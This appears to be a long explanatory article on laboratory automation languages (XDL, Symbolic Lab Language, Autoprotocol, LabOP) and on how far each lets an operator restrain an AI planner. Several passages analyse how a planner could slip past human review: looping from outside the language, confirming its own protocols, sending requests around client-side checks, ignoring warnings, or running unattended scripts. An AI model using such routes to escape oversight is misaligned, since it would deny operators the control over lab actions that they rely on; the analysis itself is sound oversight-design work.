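Loops with no limit raise the halting problem, which is unsolvable. No general procedure can decide, for every program in a Turing complete language, whether it will eventually stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), the mathematician David Hilbert believed that all mathematical problems were solvable, until Gödel, Turing and Church showed otherwise in the 1930s.

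Suppose someone had a perfect checker, which takes any program and correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Either way the checker is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether even a tiny program stops. Mathematicians did not prove the answer to the five-state Busy Beaver problem until 2024.

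The same limit applies to determining whether a program ever reaches a particular step. Any program that never adds acid can be extended with a final step, "add acid to the flask". The robot then adds the acid only if the original program finishes, so a perfect test for the acid step would solve the halting problem. Gahler and colleagues explain that the difficulty is one-sided. Running the program and seeing the acid go in settles the question, but if the acid has not gone in after a week, it may still go in later.

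They call the chemical version the "synthetic halting problem" and consider it easier to handle than the original. Reactions slow down until nothing measurable is happening, which supervising software can detect. The software can also apply a time-out or detect that a reagent has run out. But the program can keep running after the reaction ends. A loop waiting for a colour that never appears will continue until something stops it. A time-out guarantees an end, but it does not help a reviewer predict what the robot will do before then. Stopping a synthesis halfway may also leave a reactive mixture in the flask if the step that would have neutralised it has not yet run.

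A laboratory can reject programs that the language allows, and some checks work as well as before. Once the software has expanded the blueprints, every step that could run is in the file. If none of them adds acid, no combination of branches and loops can add it. A rule that rejects any program with a heating step above 100 °C will catch every program that would overheat the flask in that way. It will also reject some harmless programs in which the step would never have run, which is usually acceptable.

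The total amount a loop adds is harder to check than each addition. For example, a loop might add 1 mL of acid at a time until the mixture reaches pH 4. Each addition is small, but if the pH sensor is faulty, the robot could overfill the flask. A cap of 50 passes limits the total to 50 mL, which a compiler can compare with the flask's capacity.

If every loop has a cap like this, the program always finishes as long as each step does, and software can calculate in advance the maximum number of steps it could run. That maximum can still be large because the caps on nested loops multiply. Three nested loops, each capped at 20, could run the innermost steps 8,000 times.

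The version of ARChemist, another laboratory system, that Canty and Abolhasani examined had no protection against infinite loops. Another platform let each step modify the workflow through Python scripts, which made the language more expressive but the workflow opaque. XDL lets users set a limit on attempts, and an operator could make that limit compulsory. The language would then no longer be Turing complete, but it is hard to think of a synthesis that this would hinder.

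### The planner's own loops

Removing loops and conditions from XDL does little to restrain an AI planner that can see the results of its actions and then act again, because the planner can supply the loop itself.

Suppose a language model can call only two functions, one that reports the colour of a vial and one that changes it. The model could run the same program as the Glasgow robot by consulting the Busy Beaver's six rules after each reading, even though the interface would contain no loops or conditions. A planner that may submit only plain lists of steps can do the same by sending one short list after another.

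The Glasgow group was already using a loop outside XDL before the language had conditions. The optimiser that Leonov and colleagues built runs an XDL procedure, analyses the product, changes the amounts, times or temperatures in the file and runs it again. It stops when it reaches a target or a maximum number of runs. In one newly discovered reaction, it raised the yield from 27% to 49% over 37 runs. The chemists then widened the permitted ranges of temperature and concentration, which required no new control flow in XDL, and in 13 more runs the yield reached 77%. Some of the new temperatures were below the solvent's freezing point, and a chemist might never have tried them.

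Working in a closed loop is now standard in automated research. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that connects planning, execution and measurement in a closed loop.

Control flow inside the language still matters for reactions that would be dangerous to control from outside. A temperature-monitoring step that runs on the robot can manage them because it can respond faster than a planner that has to wait for a language model's next reply.

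Whether the language has conditions also affects how much a person approves at once. If the planner has to submit a new list of steps after each measurement, the laboratory can check or refuse every list. A single file with conditions may get one approval that covers all its branches. Leaving out conditions can therefore help a laboratory that reviews each submission, but it helps little if the laboratory accepts submissions automatically.

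An operator can also limit the outer loop. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study AI agents that work in repeated attempts. Their design gives the agent a declared budget and uses a separate check, which the agent cannot alter, to determine whether the work is complete. They prove that such a run must end, and that the operator can calculate the maximum number of attempts before authorising it. Because a late failure can send the agent back to redo an earlier stage, the guarantee requires one repair budget for the whole run rather than one for each stage. In a laboratory, a budget like this would limit how many experiments a planner could run, but not which ones.

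### More computing power, same permitted effects

Turing completeness does not by itself expand the effects a language permits. The vial robot can run any algorithm that fits on its tape, but its only physical action is moving coloured liquids between vials.

Programs in the 2020 version of XDL could do very little computation, yet one of them made lidocaine. Many published syntheses are fixed sequences of ordinary operations, which a robot can follow without making any decisions. A laboratory that wants to prevent the synthesis of certain products would therefore gain little from using a language that cannot do arithmetic.

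Feedback extends what a robot can do reliably. Adding peroxide at a fixed rate might have overheated the 25-gram reaction, but a temperature sensor let the robot slow the addition in time. This needed only one simple rule, which a dynamic step provided before XDL became Turing complete. Integration is a bigger obstacle to automating a laboratory than computing power. According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the remaining work is largely in integrating instruments, procedures and data, and much of it is specific to the chemistry involved.

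In the preprint, Gahler and colleagues concluded that the Chemputer can make any molecule with a known synthesis. The published version adds conditions: XDL must be able to express the route, the operations must be within safe limits, and the robot must have the necessary hardware. These conditions matter more than Turing completeness, because a robot with the right modules and reagents can run a known route that is a fixed list of XDL steps without being Turing complete. The group's stronger claim, that a Chemputer could make any stable molecule, also depends on assumptions about reagents, hardware and error correction.

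## How much laboratory work XDL can express

Chemists can measure XDL's reach by the operations it can describe or by the products those operations can make. These measures can differ because a chemist can often make the same product with different operations. The Glasgow group's boldest claim is about products. In *Chemputer and chemputation*, published in PNAS on 7 April, Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2026) argue that one reconfigurable machine could in principle make a detectable amount of any stable molecule that chemists can isolate. Four days earlier, Cronin and Pagel had published a paper reporting hundreds of laboratory steps that XDL could not carry out.

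### Four primitives

In the PNAS argument, laboratory work consists of four basic actions, or primitives: adding matter, subtracting matter, adding energy and subtracting energy. The salt task uses three of them. The robot adds matter twice (the salt, then the water), adds energy by heating and stirring, and subtracts matter by filtering. Distillation uses all four, because the machine heats a mixture, removes and cools the vapour, and collects the liquid.

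XDL programs are written in steps more specific than these four primitives; "add energy" alone covers both a hotplate and a stirrer. Almost any physical operation at the bench fits one of the primitives, so fitting one is little evidence that XDL has a step for it. Measurement is the main operation that doesn't fit, and the paper treats it as part of error correction.

From the primitives, Cronin and colleagues build a Chemical Synthesis Turing Machine, a chemical version of the imaginary computer that the vial robot imitated. Its tape is an endless row of vessels, each of them empty, filled or active. The head applies one primitive at a time to one vessel. The formal definition has eight parts:

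| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | The finite set of states the machine can be in |
| Σ<sub>R</sub> | The reagents |
| Σ<sub>P</sub> | The process conditions, such as temperature, pressure and catalysts |
| Γ | The tape symbols, each a reagent paired with a process condition, or a blank |
| b | The blank |
| δ | The transition function, which gives the next state, the new symbol and the head's next move |
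| q<sub>0</sub> | The starting state |
| H | The halting states |

The machine has four halting states: it reproduces a known result, reaches a predicted result that still needs optimising, discovers a new reaction, or fails beyond recovery. A predicted or new result counts as known once the machine has repeated it. A real robot has only a few vessels, but it can empty and reuse them, so the paper treats the tape as endless.

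In the vial robot, a programmer wrote every rule in the transition function's table and could have chosen any others. In the chemical machine, the programmer chooses the reagents and conditions, but the laws of chemistry determine the result, so the programmer cannot make two substances react just by writing a rule.

### Enough copies to detect

The universality claim covers only molecules that the machine can make in a detectable amount. If the chance of an error is the same at every stage of construction, the paper's condition is:

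N ≥ φ / (1 − ε)<sup>a</sup>

- N is the number of copies the machine has to make.
- φ is the number of perfect copies that a detector needs, typically between a million and 100 million.
- ε is the chance of an error at each assembly step.
- a is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining operations that could build the molecule from basic parts, when any part already built is available for reuse.

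The division makes sense only if N counts all copies, including defective ones, because the number of perfect copies needed is φ. This reading also fits the paper's explanation that the number of molecules required grows exponentially as the assembly index rises, although the paper inconsistently describes N as the number of perfect copies.

If the error rate is 5% and the assembly index is 20, about 36% of copies (0.95<sup>20</sup>) have no errors, which agrees with the paper's figure of under 40%. If the detector needs a million perfect copies, the machine has to make about 2.8 million. For a molecule about the size of a typical drug, that many copies weigh about a millionth of a billionth of a gram.

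This condition is very easy to meet. The largest runs that Rohrbach and colleagues reported in 2022 were at a 90-millimole scale, or about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. At a constant 5% error rate, a batch that size would meet the condition up to an assembly index of about 750. The true limit is probably lower, because errors may become more likely as molecules grow. In a simulation for the PNAS paper, the error rate rises with the assembly index, so the number of perfect copies falls faster. Still, a molecule can meet the condition even when a batch contains far too few perfect copies to be useful.

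The assembly index depends only on a molecule's structure, not on the number of reactions in its synthesis. For a molecule with 32 bonds, the index is between 5 (the base-2 logarithm of 32) and 31 (one less than the number of bonds). Symmetrical molecules tend to have lower values because their parts repeat. A chemist who buys a complicated building block may finish the molecule in two reactions, but the molecule's index stays the same.

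This makes ε hard to compare with anything a chemist measures, since yields describe losses per reaction. At the average yield of the group's fluorinating-agent synthesis, about 75% per step, a 20-reaction route would keep only 0.3% of the material. That amount would be easy to detect, but the route would be a poor way to make a drug.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof is by induction. The base case is that the machine can make simple compounds from elements or other simple precursors. The induction hypothesis is that it can make every compound that takes k steps. A compound that takes k + 1 steps then has a precursor that takes k steps, and some reaction turns that precursor into the target. Repeating this argument extends the proof to compounds of any finite complexity.

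Read strictly, the theorem is close to circular. Its proof assumes the most difficult part, that a suitable final reaction always exists and that the machine can run it, rather than deriving this from chemistry. The theorem also counts only molecules "accessible by chemputation" as targets, meaning molecules that a Chemputer can make, so a molecule that no Chemputer could make would not be a counterexample.

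The universality argument is more informative as a list of what a universal machine would need, including the right reagents. The abstract of the preprint *Chemputer and Chemputation* (2024) describes the set of reagents, catalysts and conditions as finite but extensible, so a chemical that a target needs can be added if it is missing. On a real Chemputer, someone has to obtain that chemical and connect it to one of roughly 20 free ports.

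The machine also needs hardware that it can reconfigure for any process. Cronin and colleagues present a general-purpose layout with a reactor, a separator, purification equipment and sensors, but they list hardware among the main practical obstacles. It is hard to build one flexible system that combines the precision of small equipment with the production capacity of large equipment.

A proof that a route to a molecule exists does not identify the route. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* acknowledges that chemists' knowledge of reactions is incomplete, especially in complex organic and biological chemistry. Its preprint avoids this problem by claiming only that the machine can make molecules with a known route. An AI planner that has a known route mainly needs to translate a procedure into XDL, but without one it has to do original research in chemistry.

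The last requirement is error correction during the run, and universality depends on it, according to the preprint's abstract. In the proposed design, sensors check the material after the reaction, the clean-up and the purification. The machine responds to a small deviation by adjusting the temperature or stirring, and to a larger one by adding reagent or allowing more time. After a serious failure, it returns to an earlier intermediate and tries different conditions.

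Some of this already exists. The 2024 optimiser and the step that pauses an addition when a mixture gets too warm both use sensor readings to correct a process. But the PNAS paper describes much of the full system in the future tense. Returning to an earlier intermediate is also harder than restoring a saved file on a computer, because the robot needs to have kept some of the intermediate or be able to make more.

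### The 117 routes

The PNAS paper also gives experimental evidence from 117 synthesis routes that the group had already run on its robots. The group chose reactions that are popular in medicinal chemistry, industrial process chemistry and the synthesis of complex natural products. The runs took from about 5.5 to more than 62 hours, at reaction temperatures from −45 °C to 140 °C. They included reactions that join carbon atoms, build rings, and add or remove protecting groups, which shield one part of a molecule while another part reacts.

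Cronin and colleagues sorted the XDL steps in these routes into the categories of their abstract machine. Two single-reaction syntheses took 13 and 18 steps. In a three-reaction synthesis of the drug atropine, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the number of reactions. If each reaction takes about 20 lines of XDL, a route with ten reactions would need about 200 lines, but it could use the same vocabulary.

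The line count should grow linearly when a robot runs reactions one after another, since each reaction adds its own block of steps. The paper's comparison covers routes of one, two and three reactions, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. Long routes also have problems that a line count does not capture, such as impurities that carry over from one reaction to the next.

The 117 routes show that XDL can describe varied chemistry, but not what share of all chemistry it covers, because every route in the sample had already run on an XDL robot. For example, the sample has no reactions at about −78 °C, the temperature of a dry-ice bath, at which chemists often run reactions with very reactive lithium compounds. Its coldest reaction was more than 30 degrees warmer.

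Other work has taken XDL beyond the synthesis of organic molecules. *Data Management and Analysis of Metal–Organic Framework Synthesis Using Data Models* (2026) describes the synthesis of porous solids made of metal atoms linked by organic molecules. Its format is based on XDL because XDL covers most general synthetic operations. A separate format covers characterising the product, which involves weighing it and examining its crystal structure with X-rays. *Reaction Kinetics using a Chemputable Framework for Data Collection and Analysis* describes XDL programs that measure how fast reactions go. The programs use two instruments connected to the Chemputer, one that measures how much light a solution absorbs and one that uses nuclear magnetic resonance to identify the compounds in it.

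### What XDL could not do

A better way to find the gaps is to translate published procedures into XDL and see which instructions fail. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026) did this in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, using a language-model system that translated each procedure, compared the result with the original text and recorded any instruction that XDL could not carry out. They grouped 350 of these instructions by similarity and derived 26 proposed features for future versions of the language.

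The researchers sorted the proposals by the kind of change each one requires. The simplest change is a new attribute, which is an extra setting on an existing step. For example, an XDL step could specify the target temperature for heating a flask, but the researchers suggest adding control over how quickly the temperature rises or falls. Without this setting, a chemist can approximate a slow rise with a series of short heating steps, though this makes the program longer.

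Other instructions need a new step. One German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of an oil bath, which XDL could not express. The system instead lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C, which served the same purpose, and the Chemputer made the product.

The hardest gaps to fill need both a new step and new equipment. One example is automated thin-layer chromatography, a quick test in which a chemist puts a drop of the mixture on a coated plate to see which compounds are present. Chemists often use it after purification to find which collected portions contain the product. In 2022, Rohrbach and colleagues worked around the lack of it with a purification module that chose the largest peak in the detector's signal without identifying the product. This rule is reasonable when most of the material is product.

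Some gaps fit more than one group. Several procedures tell the chemist to adjust a mixture to a certain pH. The version of XDL that Pagel and colleagues used did not support this, and their robot could not control pH. The system instead estimated a volume of acid or base and wrote an ordinary addition step. That may work for a familiar procedure, but if the mixture is more acidic than expected, the robot will still add the same amount and may miss the target pH.

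The researchers also searched Reaxys, a commercial database of chemical reactions, for operations that XDL lacked. They counted keywords in about 65 million procedures, sorted the 200 most frequent into 20 categories and checked which categories had no XDL step. This covered far more chemistry than the 350 flagged instructions but gave less specific results. Keywords can show which operations are common, but they give little information about the settings chemists need.

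The 350 instructions came from material that the team collected throughout the study. The total does not give a failure rate, because it does not show how many other instructions translated without difficulty. GPT-4o, a language model, flagged the instructions and could have missed some gaps or reported false ones. The list may also be partly out of date, because the team posted the first version of *Validation of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation Augmented by Large Language Models* in October 2024, before XDL had Measure steps or general conditions.

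These gaps don't contradict the claim about the four primitives. Adjusting the pH adds matter, and lifting a flask out of a hot bath reduces the energy going into it, so both fit the abstract machine even though XDL had no exact equivalent for either. The universality argument is about what a machine could do if someone supplied the steps and equipment, and the 350 instructions show what was still missing.

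Developers can close the gaps, but some take more work than others. A new step needs changes to the software that reads XDL and to the separate libraries that define how each kind of robot performs it. A new device also needs low-level software to communicate with it. The Glasgow group has already closed the gap for chemicals that react with air or moisture. *Autonomous execution of highly reactive chemical transformations in the Schlenkputer* (2024) describes a Chemputer with an inert-gas system. It ran XDL programs to make several such compounds, including a cerium compound that oxidises readily and a boron compound that is highly sensitive to moisture.

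A gap in the vocabulary is therefore an unreliable way to restrain a planner. Chemists regard the missing features as defects and intend to add them. Even before they do, a substitute may achieve the same result. Rohrbach and colleagues used substitutes because they aimed to produce the target molecule rather than translate the published text exactly, and in several cases they improved on the original. A capable planner could also use substitutes.

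### A short vocabulary and many programs

XDL has a small vocabulary, but its size is a poor measure of how much the language can do. It had 44 steps in both 2020 and 2022, although the Glasgow group had run a much wider range of reactions by 2022.

A short vocabulary can produce so many programs because the choices multiply with each line. If a language has 20 types of step and 10 possible settings for each, a programmer has 20 × 10 = 200 choices for each line. A program of 20 lines, the average length in the 2022 study, then has 200<sup>20</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>46</sup>.

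Most of these programs are useless or cannot run. They filter empty flasks, heat vessels before anything is in them, or send the product to waste. But even if only one program in 10<sup>30</sup> made sense, about 10<sup>16</sup> would remain. A computer checking one per second would need roughly 300 million years. Ten settings per step is a low estimate, since the 117 routes covered a temperature range with 186 whole-degree values.

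An operator could not make the number of programs manageable by trimming the vocabulary. Removing half of the step types would still leave 100 choices per line and 10<sup>40</sup> programs. Cutting the maximum length from 20 lines to 17 would reduce the number more, because each line removed divides it by 200. Either restriction might still allow a particular product, because its route could be short and use only common steps.

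Which steps are removed from XDL matters more than how many. The steps whose removal would restrict a planner most are often the ones ordinary chemistry relies on. Removing EvacuateAndRefill, for example, would interfere with many reactions that need an inert atmosphere, and removing Add would prevent almost everything, including legitimate work.

The number of programs also differs from the number of products. Many programs make the same product, since heating for 11 minutes instead of 10 rarely changes the outcome, but one sequence of steps can make many products if the reagents change. Rohrbach and colleagues demonstrated this with the Ugi reaction, which joins four components into one molecule. They combined two versions of one component with two versions of another and made four related products.

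With ten versions of each of the four components, the same procedure would have 10,000 possible products. Some combinations would fail or need different conditions, just as one blueprint did not suit all three catalysts, and the robot could not hold all 40 starting materials at once. But the programs that worked could differ only in the names and amounts of the reagents, so a rule that ignored the reagents would have to allow all of those products or none of them.

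## Symbolic Lab Language and Autoprotocol

XDL is a stand-alone language with its own grammar and parser. Two other languages, both made for laboratories that customers use remotely, differ from it in opposite ways. Emerald Cloud Lab's Symbolic Lab Language (SLL) is a large library of functions inside the Wolfram Language, the general-purpose language behind the mathematics software Mathematica. Programmers call such a language embedded and the general language around it the host. An Autoprotocol file, by contrast, is plain data and cannot calculate anything.

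### A laboratory language inside a general one

SLL is embedded in the Wolfram Language, so a planner writing SLL can also use everything the Wolfram Language can do. If a planner adds a step called DeleteFile to an XDL program, the parser rejects it because XDL has no such step. But DeleteFile is an ordinary Wolfram Language function, and the grammar treats it just like a function that heats a sample. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Functions* presents this breadth as a benefit, offering customers "the full Wolfram Language and its thousands of general-use functions" along with SLL, including functions for machine learning and for connecting to external systems.

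A planner that writes SLL is therefore writing general code, like the Python version of the salt task. But the code can't do anything in the laboratory unless it sends Emerald a request and Emerald's systems accept it.

SLL supports a wide range of requests. According to Frezza and Kleinbaum's *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language* (2026), laboratories had run more than a million SLL protocols by 2025, and the language covers over 400 instrument models. Their guide to the language has 1,192 pages, with chapters on organic synthesis, crystallography and experiments on living cells. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Emerald Cloud Lab makes Symbolic Lab Language open source for research* (2023) put the totals in August 2023 at about 600,000 experiments and 230 instruments.

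The 2023 announcement made SLL open source "for research use", while the 2026 guide calls it open source without that qualification. Under the standard definition, an open-source licence cannot restrict the purpose of use, so the difference could matter to a company that wants to build on SLL. It matters less for restraining a planner, because published code lets a planner study how SLL prepares a request but gives it no control over Emerald's servers.

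### What one function call leaves out

Most laboratory work in SLL goes through experiment functions, each of which takes some samples and a set of options. Suppose a tube of salt and water is already at Emerald. A request to dissolve the salt, filter the solution and check its concentration might look roughly like this:

```
ExperimentMeasureRefractiveIndex[ saltSample,
    Incubate              -> True,
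    IncubationTemperature -> 40 Celsius,
    MixUntilDissolved     -> True,
    Filtration            -> True ]
```

The refractive index describes how strongly a liquid bends light, and it rises with the amount of dissolved salt. Heating and filtering were separate steps in XDL but are now preparation options for a measurement. MixUntilDissolved replaces the loop needed in XDL, and the related MaxIncubationTime setting limits the mixing time.

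The call does not specify the filter's pore size, the filtering instrument or the volume to measure, so SLL's software fills in these options. The function described in Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentMeasureRefractiveIndexOptions* returns the values that the software would use, so a user can see them in advance. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentAutoclaveOptions* shows that the equivalent function for autoclaves, which sterilise equipment with steam, can also display potential problems with a request. Users who want different defaults can name an earlier protocol as a template.

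Automatic settings make unfamiliar techniques easier to use. In *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, Arias and Taylor describe moving part of their DNA research from Carnegie Mellon University to Emerald. They expect that researchers will eventually be able to try a new technique by reading a function's documentation and letting the software choose most of the settings.

The same feature is a drawback for a reviewer, because the five lines above leave much of the experiment undecided. A person who approves them also approves whatever the software chooses. The reviewer needs the completed list of options to know what will happen. The planner can use that list too. It can preview a request, read the reported problems, change the settings and try again before submitting anything.

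### From request to bench

A successful call creates a protocol object, which is a database record of one experiment. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol]* lists its fields, which include the author, the script that created the protocol and the samples it will use. Other fields hold the settings for each stage of preparation and the batches in which the laboratory will run the work. The record also stores monitoring data, such as a log from the liquid-handling robot and the pressure of the nitrogen supply before the experiment starts.

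A new protocol waits in a cart until someone calls the function documented in Emerald Cloud Lab's *ConfirmProtocol*, which sends it to the laboratory to run as soon as possible. Emerald calls a slot in which a protocol can run a "thread". According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Experiment Tracking And Management*, if no thread is free, the protocol joins a backlog, where the customer can change its position, return it to the cart or cancel it.

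A planner that can run any SLL code can confirm its own protocols, because ConfirmProtocol is itself an SLL function. A customer who wants a person to approve each experiment while it is in the cart has to give the planner an interface that lets it create protocols but not confirm them.

After confirmation, Emerald's software turns the protocol into detailed instructions and schedules them around the available reagents and instruments. According to Arias and Taylor, technicians run the automated instruments and do the jobs for which no suitable automated system exists. Either a technician or a robot can do some jobs. For example, a field in the protocol object specifies which of them will divide a sample into portions. A missing robot module is therefore less of a limit at Emerald than on a Chemputer.

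Sharing the work also makes failures hard to trace. Arias and Taylor lost valuable samples to both software faults and operators' mistakes, and sometimes they could only look for the cause by repeating the experiment. Scientists at a bench constantly check things without thinking, such as whether a pipette has drawn up liquid. A remote user cannot make these checks, and neither can an AI planner that works through SLL. The planner can read the data and logs, but it will miss anything that nobody measured.

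### Where a request can be refused

According to Emerald's documentation, each field of a protocol object accepts only values that match a pattern. For example, the volume of a portion must be greater than zero microlitres, and the number of repeats must be a positive whole number. ConfirmProtocol returns an error if the protocol is not in the cart. Nobody can change a protocol's priority or start date once the protocol is running, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadProtocolPriority*.

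Most of these checks concern the form of a request or its place in the queue. As users, Arias and Taylor found that the software catches many badly written procedures but does not check whether a procedure follows good laboratory practice. A mistake it misses can produce a valid protocol with settings the user never wanted.

The documentation entries for the protocol object and ConfirmProtocol do not establish whether Emerald's servers repeat the experiment functions' checks or apply further ones. The protocol object records when a protocol "was accepted and added to the queue", but the description of that field does not define acceptance. The only error listed for ConfirmProtocol is the one about the cart.

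Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case*, a marketing article, contrasts the company with contract research firms, whose customers have to go through consultants between designing an experiment and running it. Emerald's customers can skip that stage and keep control of the scientific decisions. People may still review requests in other ways, such as by screening customers and orders.

Where a check runs is especially important for an embedded language. If a check runs only in a function alongside the planner's own code, the planner may be able to alter the function or send the request by another route. A check on the laboratory's servers applies whatever code produced the request. To judge SLL as a limit on a planner, an outsider would need to know which checks run on the servers, and can't tell without knowing what "accepted" means.

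Some requests fail because of the equipment rather than a rule. Arias and Taylor wanted to use their own buffers, solutions that control acidity, in a common method for separating DNA, but the instrument did not allow it. In their own laboratory they could have improvised, but at Emerald they could use only what the software offered. They regard some loss of flexibility as unavoidable in a laboratory that has to run reliably for many users. Emerald did change some functions to support their work, so its vocabulary, like XDL's, grows when users need something it lacks.

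### Scripts that outlast the request

A single function call usually creates one experiment. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentScript* describes how a user can connect several experiments with a script. Protocols run one after another unless the script marks them as parallel. A script can pause and notify the user, or loop by jumping back to a labelled line, for instance to keep mixing a sample until it dissolves. Because the host language is Turing complete, SLL had general loops and conditions years before XDL did.

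If a script chooses its second experiment after seeing the results of the first, the laboratory cannot review the whole plan in advance, just as it cannot with single function calls. Yang and colleagues class interfaces like SLL as imperative, meaning that the user issues commands in order, and argue against them. They prefer a declarative file, which describes the desired experiment so that software can check it against the state of the laboratory before anything runs. A single SLL protocol object comes close to that because it is a stored description with explicit settings, but a script that creates many such objects does not.

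The script option IgnoreWarnings makes a script continue even if a call inside it produces a warning. An operator who wants to stop a planner therefore has to use an error, because whoever writes the script can choose to ignore warnings.

Scripts can also run without anyone watching. Smith and Hou, two Emerald engineers, describe a service called Manifold in *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS*. Manifold, fully in use since November 2021, lets users run arbitrary code in containers, which are isolated software packages, with full access to the laboratory's programming interfaces and database. Jobs can start at a set time or when something in the database changes. Emerald's own routine tasks, such as inventory checks, helped raise the total from about 1,000 to about 5,000 scripts a week.

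With access to Manifold, a planner could set up a program that reacts to every new result without further involvement from the language model. Emerald can limit how many jobs each user submits, which restricts the amount of computing but does not separate harmless jobs from those the laboratory would want to refuse.

### Coscientist at Emerald

Language models were writing SLL by 2023. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) gave Coscientist a guide to all of Emerald's functions for running experiments. GPT-4, the model behind Coscientist, had no prior knowledge of SLL, so this was a useful test of learning from documentation. In every example they reported, Coscientist picked suitable functions for a plain-English request. A second copy of GPT-4 then condensed the documentation for the chosen function, keeping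 the details of its syntax and options, and wrote a block of code for the planner to build on.

Coscientist's planner had only four commands, but the one that ran an experiment took code as input. Like an agent with a shell tool, the planner could therefore do anything that could be written in code the laboratory would accept.

The preprint's main chemistry experiments used a local liquid-handling robot. The journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Nature, December 2023), also reports a run at Emerald. Coscientist wrote SLL code for high-performance liquid chromatography, a method that separates the components of a liquid, and the laboratory ran it on a standard sample of caffeine. Emerald's software chose the column, the solvents and how to vary their proportions during the run. The code worked, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample.

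The run shows that a model could learn enough from documentation to write a request that Emerald accepted, and that the software's automatic settings made this easier. But one run on a standard sample is little evidence of how reliably the system could write SLL. The bubble was the kind of bench fault that a correct program cannot prevent.

### A file that cannot compute

Autoprotocol came from Transcriptic, a cloud-laboratory company that later changed its name to Strateos. Its files are written in JSON, a widely used text format for lists and named values. An instruction to put a plate of salt-water samples in a centrifuge looks like this:

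```
{
  "op": "spin",
  "object": "salt plate",
  "acceleration": "1000:g",
  "duration": "1:minute"
}
```

The instruction is to spin the plate, a tray of small wells, at 1,000 times the force of gravity for one minute. Another part of the file lists every container, with its type and what the laboratory should do with it afterwards, such as throw it away.

JSON has no arithmetic, variables or conditions, so if a time depends on a calculation, someone has to do the calculation first and put the answer in the file. *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) describes Autoprotocol's control flow as a strict sequence without branches. The halting problem therefore does not arise, and software can add up the total amount specified for each reagent in the file.

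Such files are tedious to write by hand. As Bartley and colleagues explain, Autoprotocol can address only one location at a time, so an operation on a whole plate has to name every well. Putting three liquids into each well of a 96-well plate means specifying 288 transfers. Users therefore tend to write a script, and Autoprotocol's Python library turns it into JSON. In simplified form:

```
for well in plate.all_wells():
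    protocol.transfer(salt_water, well, "50:microliter")

print(json.dumps(protocol.as_dict()))
```

The script can do anything Python can, but the laboratory receives only the JSON it produces, after the script has finished. A reviewer can read that JSON instead of predicting how the script will behave.

An operator can use this arrangement to restrict an AI planner while still letting it write Python. The planner writes and runs its scripts in a container that has no connection to the laboratory or the internet, and the operator's software sends only the finished JSON to the laboratory. This restriction no longer works if the planner also has credentials for another laboratory interface that accepts code.

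An Autoprotocol file is pure data, but a user can leave out certain settings, which then follow the vendor's defaults. The library can also add instructions that the user didn't write. According to Autoprotocol's documentation, the function that runs a protocol script adds a seal or cover at the end, by default, for containers that need one. This happens before the library produces the file, so a reviewer can see the added instructions there. On the Chemputer, by contrast, the compiler adds washes that are not in the XDL file.

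As with plain XDL, a planner can still react to results by sending one file after another. Bartley and colleagues built software that translates branching protocols into Autoprotocol. When the next step depends on a measurement, the software may have to produce several files, and a person chooses which to run next based on the result. An AI planner could make that choice instead.

A simple format also does not guarantee that a procedure will work. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, criticise XDL, Autoprotocol and similar systems for doing little to check whether a protocol is physically feasible. A clearly written protocol can still include a step in which a robot arm has to put a plate into a closed machine.

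Transcriptic's customers may have had less freedom than Autoprotocol allows. Arias and Taylor contrast Emerald, which offers a broad range of instruments, with Strateos, which concentrated on predefined workflows for areas such as drug discovery. In April 2023 Strateos announced that it was shifting towards cloud laboratories at customers' own sites.

Newer systems still use JSON for laboratory work. *LabCompiler*'s format stores each operation with the sentence it came from and a list of the operations that must come before it. It keeps calculations separate from physical work. If a protocol says to measure how much light samples absorb and then calculate their concentrations, the measurement becomes an operation and the calculation becomes a note attached to it. A reviewer who cares only about physical effects can ignore the notes.

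### LabOP, Aquarium and BioCoder

The Laboratory Open Protocol language (LabOP), which Bartley and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper, is a data format like Autoprotocol, but it supports loops, branches and parallel steps. A protocol language therefore doesn't have to be an embedded language like SLL to have loops. The paper's main example calibrates an instrument by measuring four wells of water and four wells of suspended silica. In one variant, the protocol checks whether the readings are within tolerance and measures again if they are not.

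XDL now belongs in the same category. Its files are also data, but Measure steps and Repeat blocks let them describe any computation. Storing a program as data keeps out functions like DeleteFile as long as the vocabulary has no equivalent, but the program's behaviour is predictable only if the format also restricts control flow, as Autoprotocol does.

Anyone can extend LabOP's vocabulary by defining a library of new operations. Seven of the 11 activities in the calibration example came from libraries rather than from the language itself. Software checks that a LabOP file is complete and consistent, and can then convert it into Autoprotocol, into code for Opentrons robots, or into written instructions for a person. In 2023 LabOP was a prototype under development as an open community project. King's 2026 survey groups LabOP with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts,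 and places Autoprotocol and XDL among executable languages.

Aquarium, from the University of Washington, is closer to SLL. Its protocols are programs in Ruby, a general-purpose language, but technicians carry out the steps while the software guides them and tracks the inventory. Hsu and colleagues still used it in January 2026 as their example of a system with technicians in the loop. Vaishnavi Ananthanarayanan and William Thies published BioCoder in 2010. It is a C++ library that produces readable instructions for biologists, and is now mainly of interest as a forerunner of the others.

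The table compares these languages with XDL. For the embedded languages, control flow refers to the program that generates the steps.

| Language | Form | Control flow | Where a request can be refused | Who runs the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDL | Stand-alone data format (XML) | Loops and conditions | Parser and compiler | Robots, with some help from chemists |
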